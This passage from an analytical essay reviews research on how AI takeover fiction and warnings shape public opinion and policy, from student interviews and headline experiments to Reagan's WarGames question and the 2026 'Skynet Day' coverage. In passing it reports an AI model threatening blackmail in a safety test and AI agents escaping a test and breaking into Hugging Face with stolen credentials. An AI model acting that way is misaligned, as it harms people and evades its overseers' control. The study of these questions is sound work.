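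A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so negative that their own views of it became more positive, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. If that happens often, takeover stories could make some people less concerned about AI risk.

The stories also reached students who had never watched them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said, and another knew about takeovers from friends and internet jokes. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight thought it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight were among the 50.

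This is a serious problem for studies that compare viewers with non-viewers. If people who never watch these films learn the plot anyway, the two groups will hold similar beliefs even if the films have shaped both. A weak correlation such as the one Banks found may therefore understate fiction's influence on the whole culture.

Students in the second round relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that machines would not be truly creative for a long time, if ever, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second. Some students felt that using AI exposed the exaggerations of fiction. It didn't calm others, who wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

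### How far the interviews can be trusted

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that they can't generalise statistically from 60 students in one city, and that young, educated people may differ from others in how much they fear AI and how many dystopian stories they have seen. They think the Hungarian setting matters less, because Hollywood dominates science fiction there and none of the students mentioned a Hungarian work. Their results are still weak evidence about audiences in countries such as Japan, where friendly robots are familiar characters.

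Another weakness of the comparison is that different students took part in the two rounds, so some of the change might come from who they were. With only 30 people in a round, a few talkative science fiction fans could noticeably change the results.

Films also may not be the cause of the gap. Bad futures may be easier to describe whatever people have watched, because one failure can ruin a society, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology that has inspired few films. If people described its dangers just as vividly and its benefits just as vaguely, a shortage of hopeful stories about AI would not be the main explanation.

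Vicsek and Pinter's political conclusions are more speculative than their findings. They argue that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it harder to debate what they want or work towards it. They also worry that people who place the danger centuries away will feel little need to act now and will pay less attention to existing problems. Both ideas are reasonable, but the interviews didn't measure how students voted, what they campaigned for or whether they wanted AI regulated. A vivid picture of disaster could also help people agree on what they want to prevent.

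### Do audiences treat films as forecasts?

Earlier British research, on a different subject, also found that people distinguish fiction from what they expect to happen. Jenny Kitzinger (2010) studied how people thought about biotechnology, which is also the subject of frightening films. According to Vicsek and Pinter's summary, she found that most people didn't treat science fiction as a simple guide to what would probably happen. In focus groups on new technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) found that people used fiction mostly as a metaphor or an illustration and less as a source of facts.

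This evidence is old, and it concerns biotechnology, which differs from AI in an important way. People now talk every day to machines that sound a little like the ones in films, and biotechnology has no equivalent. But the Budapest students made much the same distinction more than a decade later.

The films may still affect what people expect. Someone can reject the events of *The Terminator* but accept its assumption that the danger comes from a machine with a will of its own. That would be a framing effect, and people might not notice it in themselves. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, and the seven students who denied any influence and then brought up science fiction may be an example.

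Experts tend to worry more about the influence of these stories than audiences do. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed scholars from several disciplines who study the future of AI. Many of them thought the dominant stories, which present AI as either a threat or an easy solution, mislead the public and distract from how AI works in everyday life. One spoke of a "story crisis". The interviews are good evidence of what these scholars believe and which stories they think are missing, but they don't directly measure what the public believes. Experts may overestimate how easily films mislead people, who may themselves underestimate how much films have influenced them.

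Chubb, Reed and Cowling want more realistic stories about what AI does now, while Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious stories about good societies. Vicsek and Pinter also recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Realistic stories might correct mistaken beliefs about today's AI but would do little for students who couldn't picture a good society a century from now. Detailed hopeful stories might help those students, but they could also mislead people in the opposite direction, because a pleasant future isn't more likely just because it is easy to imagine.

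## What experiments show about takeover warnings

Supporters of the distraction hypothesis argue that takeover warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made this case, calling talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and comparing it to a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender took the same side that year in *Scientific American*, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

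The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that *Nature*'s editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Since AI might kill eight billion people, Price wants a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit, he suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

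Applied mechanically, the rule would exclude almost any technology that someone could tell a frightening enough story about. A 1 in 100 chance of losing seven lives is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. To keep the expected loss that low with eight billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 114 billion. Price calls this kind of objection reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median answer was 5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

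This is a good argument for studying the danger, but it doesn't show whether talking about it distracts people. A risk can deserve attention and still take attention away from other risks. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and argues that regulators have to deal with both, though he accepts that time and money are limited. He offers no data on whether hearing about extinction changes people's other worries.

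### Headlines about catastrophe

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

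Participants then rated possible consequences of AI. In February they rated capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked for all three ratings.

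The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. In June the researchers also asked about capability on a ten-point scale, and ratings rose by 0.31 points. This effect is smaller, because it is about 3 per cent of the scale's range, compared with about 6 per cent on the five-point scale that month.

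It also stopped being statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, ordinary tests would on average appear to confirm three or four of them by chance, so the researchers raised their P values to allow for this. (A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really had none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

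If the distraction hypothesis is right, the existential headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines (points) | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
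| Likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the first is statistically significant after correction. The one decrease, which narrowly missed significance, was in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could fairly call this a warning sign, but the decrease did not reappear in June.

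The June figures also indicate roughly how large an effect the researchers could have missed. A rise of 0.11 points with an uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the 95 per cent range for the true effect runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The ranges for the other two ten-point ratings are similar. Headlines like these might therefore reduce concern about immediate harms slightly, but the June data make a fall of half a point unlikely. The May result lies outside this range. That could be due to chance, or because half the participants in May were British, or because each of them rated only one statement about immediate harms instead of several.

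### What the headlines can't settle

The experiments count against one version of the distraction hypothesis, that becoming more worried about extinction makes readers less worried about bias or lost jobs. In the February experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

*Nature*'s editors were at least as worried about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, whereas survey participants who rate each danger separately can give them all the highest score. A better test would make people choose, for instance by dividing a fixed budget between research on bias and research on keeping control of superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes and measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, but their conclusion about distraction rests on the separate ratings.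 Even a budget exercise wouldn't show whether legislators had put off a law on biased software because they were discussing extinction, or whether the warnings help technology companies avoid regulation.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms and that of AI's benefits. These ratings also can't show whether people reason as Price recommends, because his rule depends on extinction being enormously worse than other disasters, and participants couldn't express so large a difference on a scale that stops at ten.

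Participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. Five more headlines are a small addition to what people had already seen. By 2024 the control group had seen more than a year of news about ChatGPT, including many warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already distracted people from immediate harms, the experiments wouldn't detect it, because the control group would be distracted too.

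### Seven pages of warnings

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans with no background in computing questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages. The results include only the 815 people who got at least seven of the nine comprehension questions right.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms matters. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, with each explanation written in either human or non-human terms. For example, people reading about language models were told either that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers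 combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

A fifth group read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and an Anthropic report on tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Although the packet consists of three separate pieces of nonfiction rather than one continuous story, it covers much of the takeover plot, including AI systems whose aims drift and that might seek power by hacking, gathering resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure.

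The 97 people who read it and passed the comprehension test became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. They also lost confidence in safety testing, by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. The researchers treat anything above 10 as strong evidence, though a large factor doesn't mean the change was large.

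Their test compares Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the other groups is more informative, because chance decided who read which packet:

| Average change after reading (five-point scales) | Doomsday | Language models (two versions) | Recommendation systems (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher = better) | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
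| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Agreement that people may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

The other groups became slightly more positive about AI, so they differed from the Doomsday readers by about half a point on each of the first two questions.

In the third row, even people who had just read about catastrophe seemed less worried about losing control, though Hou and colleagues found the evidence for a change among these Doomsday readers inconclusive. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements used after the reading were more extreme than those used before. For example, people first considered whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether they might be unable to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell least among Doomsday readers, roughly 0.2 points less than among people who read about language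 models. The Doomsday packet may therefore have made people more afraid of losing control, but the researchers did not test this difference.

The packet had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers. This is further evidence against distraction, but it is modest because expecting AI to take jobs isn't the same as worrying about it.

The experiment can't show which part of the packet changed people's minds. Some readers may have trusted Hinton, while others may have been struck by Claude's attempt at blackmail. Readers who learn about that test also learn a fact about AI, unlike people who have only watched a frightening film.

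### Films and killer robots

In an older experiment, reported in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans about "killer robots", weapons that can select and attack targets without a person's decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose such weapons, but this correlation doesn't show that the films caused their opposition.

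In the experimental part of their study, Young and Carpenter reminded some participants of popular culture before asking for their opinions. The reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition among the heaviest viewers of science fiction. They found less evidence that a campaign could change opinion simply by mentioning *The Terminator*.

This pattern fits a combination of cultivation and availability, since a reminder should have the most effect on people who can recall many images of armed robots. But the study came out four years before ChatGPT, and it was about weapons under an army's control rather than a machine takeover. People can also oppose killer robots for reasons unrelated to takeover, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a mistake.

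### Making a distant risk feel close

Readers of a takeover story have to imagine something that has never happened. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make unfamiliar dangers feel more personal. Their program uses details of a participant's life to write the opening of a story in which an event disrupts it. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the program suggests the next few words.

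Their two experiments used stories about cuts to science funding and an attack on satellites, not about AI risk. In the funding story, tested with 1,007 people, the cuts meant that the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist doctor. In the satellite story, tested with 894 people, the attack disrupted everyday services such as card payments and navigation. Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

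Writing a story about their own lives made people feel that both risks were closer. The effect was just under 0.4 standard deviations compared with reading the ready-made story, and 0.8 to 0.9 compared with unrelated writing. An effect of 0.4 would put the average person who wrote a story above about 65 per cent of those who read one.

Their political opinions changed less reliably. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story and by 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10 respectively, and the second increase was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years.

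Most people meet takeover stories that someone else has written, so the ready-made stories are the closer comparison. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives a rough estimate of their effect compared with unrelated writing. They made the risks feel closer by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but changed support by only about 0.13 for satellites and −0.06 for science funding, and neither change in support is clearly different from zero. However, the science story described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so it wasn't a warning.

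These results also give only limited support to the theory of narrative transportation, which predicts that absorbed readers are easier to persuade. People who felt more absorbed tended to support action more. But when the researchers compared their program with the ready-made stories, the personal stories seemed to change opinions mainly by making the issue feel relevant. The program increased absorption only through that feeling of relevance. This analysis is correlational, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel that an issue was relevant to them.

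Participants' comments suggest why a detailed scenario can both persuade and backfire. The satellite story helped some people notice how much they relied on systems they had never thought about. "It made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life," one wrote. But 29 of the 78 substantive complaints about the exercise were that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also focused so much on their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy that might have prevented them.

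A takeover story could have the same problems. A reader who imagines their own city without power may take the danger more seriously, or may decide that the story is absurd. It is also unclear whether opinions about AI takeover are as easy to change as opinions about satellite security. Few people have studied AI takeover, but most already know the basic story, and AI is often in the news.

### An hour with a speaker

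In March 2026, Nate Soares, who believes the warnings about an AI takeover, spoke to an audience at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and about 13 minutes taking questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the report on the survey, so Soares helped assess his own talk.

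About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* puts their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 50 per cent beforehand and 70 per cent afterwards. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges, and it moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

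People who knew less beforehand changed their minds more:

| How much people had heard about AI existential risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it before.)

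Two experts account for the whole fall in the last row, so it is very weak evidence. The general pattern is more believable, partly because Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject. Newcomers may have learned more because the arguments were new to them, and they may also have been less able to spot a weak argument.

Confidence rose too, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards 96 per cent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

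No control group heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Soares's arguments. People who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised estimates both before and after the talk.

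### From worry to action

People can become more worried about AI without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about the risks of AI, and they think the danger of extinction is real.

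Researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

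This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Someone who found all 18 messages compelling would still have to pick one in each set as the least compelling. An existential warning might therefore lead some people to act who would otherwise have done nothing, even if it ranked low. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and people often sign fewer petitions than they expect to.

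Three messages are a small sample of what could be written on a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Existential risk might have done better with better-written messages, but its poor results in nearly every group suggest that wording wasn't the only problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers think underestimating exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to many readers. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to warnings about AI.

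The first explanation does not easily account for *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Few subjects remind people more of death, yet the campaigners count the film among those that successfully mobilised the public. They say it worked because viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents could make takeover warnings more persuasive too. The message test took place in October 2025, nine months before the break-ins by AI agents came to light, so its ranking may be out of date.

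The campaigners recommend starting with harms to jobs, children and relationships. They hope public anger about these harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that governments might stop at something much smaller, such as age limits for chatbots. Their strategy would use concern about immediate harms to reduce existential risk, which is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. *Nature*'s editors would probably welcome the advice to talk less about extinction, though for a different reason.

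### Testing a whole takeover story

None of these studies tested a complete takeover story. The Doomsday packet came closest, but it was a collection of articles. Most of the experiments on AI risk used news or other nonfiction, so they can't show whether a story with characters and a plot has more effect than the same claims presented as an argument.

None of the experiments measured lasting effects either. The researchers asked their questions in the same session as the reading, writing or talk, when any effect of availability should be strongest. A change of half a point on a five-point scale could almost disappear within a week or last for years.

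The samples also share a weakness. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Ashkinaze and colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These people are used to reading short texts carefully and answering questions about them, so they may not react as someone would when watching a film for fun.

Researchers could fill most of these gaps with a fairly simple experiment. One group would read the race ending of *AI 2027*, another would read the same claims as a plain argument, and a third would read an unrelated story of similar length. Everyone would estimate the likelihood and severity of a takeover, say which remedies they wanted, and divide a fixed budget between existential risk and immediate harms. They would answer the same questions again three months later.

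Such an experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.23 takes about 300, which is the number Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for. If the effect halved over three months, the researchers would need four times as many, or about 1,200 per group. If a third of the participants didn't come back, they would have to start with 1,800, or 5,400 in all. That is half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

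Even this experiment couldn't test cultivation. Most participants would already know the plot, as the students in Budapest did, so the experiment would measure the effect of hearing the story once more, which may be much smaller than the effect of growing up with it.

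## When officials and reporters used the story

A film that hardly changes its average viewer's opinions could still matter if it influences a president. Experiments would miss this because they average results over hundreds of members of the public. Memos, interviews and speeches might show it, and five episodes come up often enough to be worth checking.

### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to overtake people fairly quickly, since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described.

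These are Turing's own words, so he almost certainly had the novel in mind. He had also listed Butler's chapters on machines in the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He took the ending from Butler, but his argument for it doesn't depend on the novel. Butler's treatise relies on competition and on people's need for engines, while Turing relied on how fast machines could learn.

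The talk also had little chance of changing a decision, because Turing wasn't advising a government and the text appeared in print only after his death. It is now often quoted. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* repeats his sentence about machines taking control but leaves out his reference to the satirical novel *Erewhon*, which makes the sentence look more like a scientist's forecast.

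### A president asks about *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) describes what followed, using interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

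The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Some lawmakers hid smiles. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984, fifteen months after he asked the question, Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a directive usually known as NSDD-145.

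Reagan had asked about a person breaking into a computer. *WarGames* is also about the danger of letting a computer control nuclear missiles, but the directive deals with spies, terrorists and criminals who might break into government systems. If the film influenced the directive, it did so through its story of a teenage hacker rather than its warning about computer control.

There is fairly good evidence that the film had some influence. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who later became the directive's main author. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, confirms that the film stayed on Reagan's mind. He remembers that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could happen.

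The dates fit too, but they also suggest another explanation. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing note from that September. According to the note, a National Security Council aide had set up a group to rewrite a Carter-era telecommunications directive from 1977. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after the screening. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, prepared the draft, and the CIA official thought adding computers changed its scope significantly.

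Reagan's interest in the film could explain that addition, but so could the NSA's wish for a larger role, or its knowledge of the danger from its own long history of hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications. Neither the draft nor the final directive mentions *WarGames*, but officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential order even if it had prompted them.

Pressure from Congress is another possible cause. In October 1983, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, called for a comprehensive policy in its testimony *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*. GAO later recalled that a House subcommittee recommended revising federal guidance the following April. But *WarGames* may also have influenced Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, says that members watched clips from it at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws. Real hackers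 were also in the news in the summer of 1983, after a group from Milwaukee called the 414s broke into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere. The film's influence is very hard to separate from that of everything else happening in those months.

The film itself drew on expert advice. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that intruders could get into shared networks. When the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning reached Reagan through the film and then came back to Latham, a Pentagon official who was an old friend of Ware's and already believed it. Lasker, whose parents had regularly hosted the Reagans, arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan's office.

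The film probably prompted a president to ask a question that specialists had been ready to answer for years. It may have brought the directive forward or widened its scope, but a similar directive could well have followed without the film.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, a defensible claim. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the main character, goes further and credits the film with persuading both superpowers to take more of their systems offline, but he gives no evidence. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying Reagan had formed those opinions long before. His denial and the story about the directive could both be true, since Reagan had probably thought much less about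 computer security.

The National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (1985), which the directive created, issued its rules of procedure that March, although MEL Magazine's account claims the committee never formed. Congress objected to giving the NSA responsibility for civilian computers and passed a law to override that part of the directive.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

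In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel, and governments compete to control it. Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David. On 30 October 2023, he signed a broad executive order on AI that included a requirement for developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government.

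The link comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed knew firsthand what Biden watched, but he was promoting a new policy to a reporter, and he claimed only that the film had added to Biden's concern.

He also described more direct causes. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Officials had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May, and on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in America, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. The film might have made Biden more eager to sign the order, but his staff were working on AI before it came out.

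Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the film shaped American policy, that policy lasted less than fifteen months.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about AI and had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, a reference to Daniel Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. The evidence that Vance read it is his own recorded statement, and he didn't say which parts had impressed him.

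Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He also thought the American government was poorly equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

That July the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. It promised fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres, but also supported testing the most advanced models for security risks and research into controlling AI systems. The support for testing and research may reflect the influence of *AI 2027*, though officials had many other sources for such ideas. The rest of the plan fits Vance's warning in Paris in February, before the scenario came out, that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

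In the scenario's race ending, a committee keeps using a dangerous AI largely because a Chinese rival is close behind. Vance gave much the same reason for doubting that America could pause. The writers meant the committee's decision as a warning, but a politician who already believes in the race can read it as confirmation that he has to win.

### "Skynet Day"

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, people on Western social media began calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. The Associated Press used the label four days later in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), which WTOP News also carried. The report doesn't say who invented the label or how many people used it.

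Unlike Judgment Day in *Terminator 2*, when Skynet attacks, Skynet Day is the date on which many people were reading about a break-in that a machine had already carried out. OpenAI had made its announcement on 21 July.

The reporters open by saying that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us", and that his film now looks more like a forecast. They later say that Skynet is not imminent, and they think Cameron probably wasn't trying to warn anyone, because the idea reportedly came to him in a fever dream. In 2023, however, he called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger, and a year later he said that "the Skynet problem" was real.

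The report's other comparisons are mostly about clever creatures getting past barriers. In *Aliens* the queen learns to use a lift, and in *Jurassic Park* the velociraptors work out how to open a door. These comparisons fit the incident best, because the agents did escape from a test and use stolen credentials. Skynet's most important features have no equivalent in the incident, since the agents had no nuclear weapons and nothing suggests that they regarded humanity as an enemy.

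The Associated Press then turns to Lavender, software that the Israeli military uses to rank people by how likely they are to be militants. The military says that analysts and senior officers check the targets. One Reddit user had already described Lavender as Skynet with a pleasant name. Using the same name for agents that escape a test and an army that relies too heavily on software makes it easy to miss that these are different problems. Better containment might have stopped the agents, but such an army needs rules about who may order an attack.

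The qualifications can also disappear when other newspapers shorten a story. Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* keeps the opening about Cameron's warning but omits the summary of the films' plot and the statement that Skynet is not at hand.

A 2026 commentary in the Japanese newspaper *Sekai Nippo* stresses the differences much more. Its writer, Takafumi Honda, points out that the film's Skynet becomes self-aware and treats humanity as its enemy, whereas these agents had no will or hostility and chose a method people hadn't foreseen to reach a goal. Honda thinks Western news organisations are really worried about autonomous AI attacking infrastructure, financial systems and military networks, not about human extinction.

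Honda is right that hatred played no part, but this is limited comfort, because the machine in Bostrom's scenario covers people's farms with solar panels without hating anyone. A better reason for calm is that the agents didn't try to keep control of anything people need to live. Honda also overstates how far the Western press had set extinction aside. The Associated Press called the breach a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. Honda himself ends by saying the film's warnings are becoming harder to dismiss as fantasy.

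By September, American journalists were using several films to interpret the same events. On NPR's *Cineplexity*, the presenter Scott Detrow took from *The Terminator* the simple lesson that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. He was thinking partly of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, and he didn't believe AI was close to taking over nuclear silos. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel preferred *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, escapes, and leaves him locked in to die. Brumfiel thought the ending showed that nobody had known what the robot was thinking, and the odd messages the Hugging Face agents had sent one another gave him a similar feeling.

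The film people think of affects which remedy seems obvious to them. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* will want to keep AI away from weapons. Someone who thinks of *Ex Machina* will want to find out what a system is doing before trusting it, which is more relevant to agents that escaped from a test. Brumfiel doubted that the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario "just yet", and said he was unsettled because nobody knows how these systems work.

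People inside the industry used plainer language. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember the breach as the first true AI safety incident. NPR played a clip of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, warning that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". Detrow then brought up *The Matrix*. Neither the Associated Press nor NPR quotes a legislator or the head of an AI company using the Skynet comparison. The Associated Press report's example from an official dates from 2016, when General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He meant that machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them.

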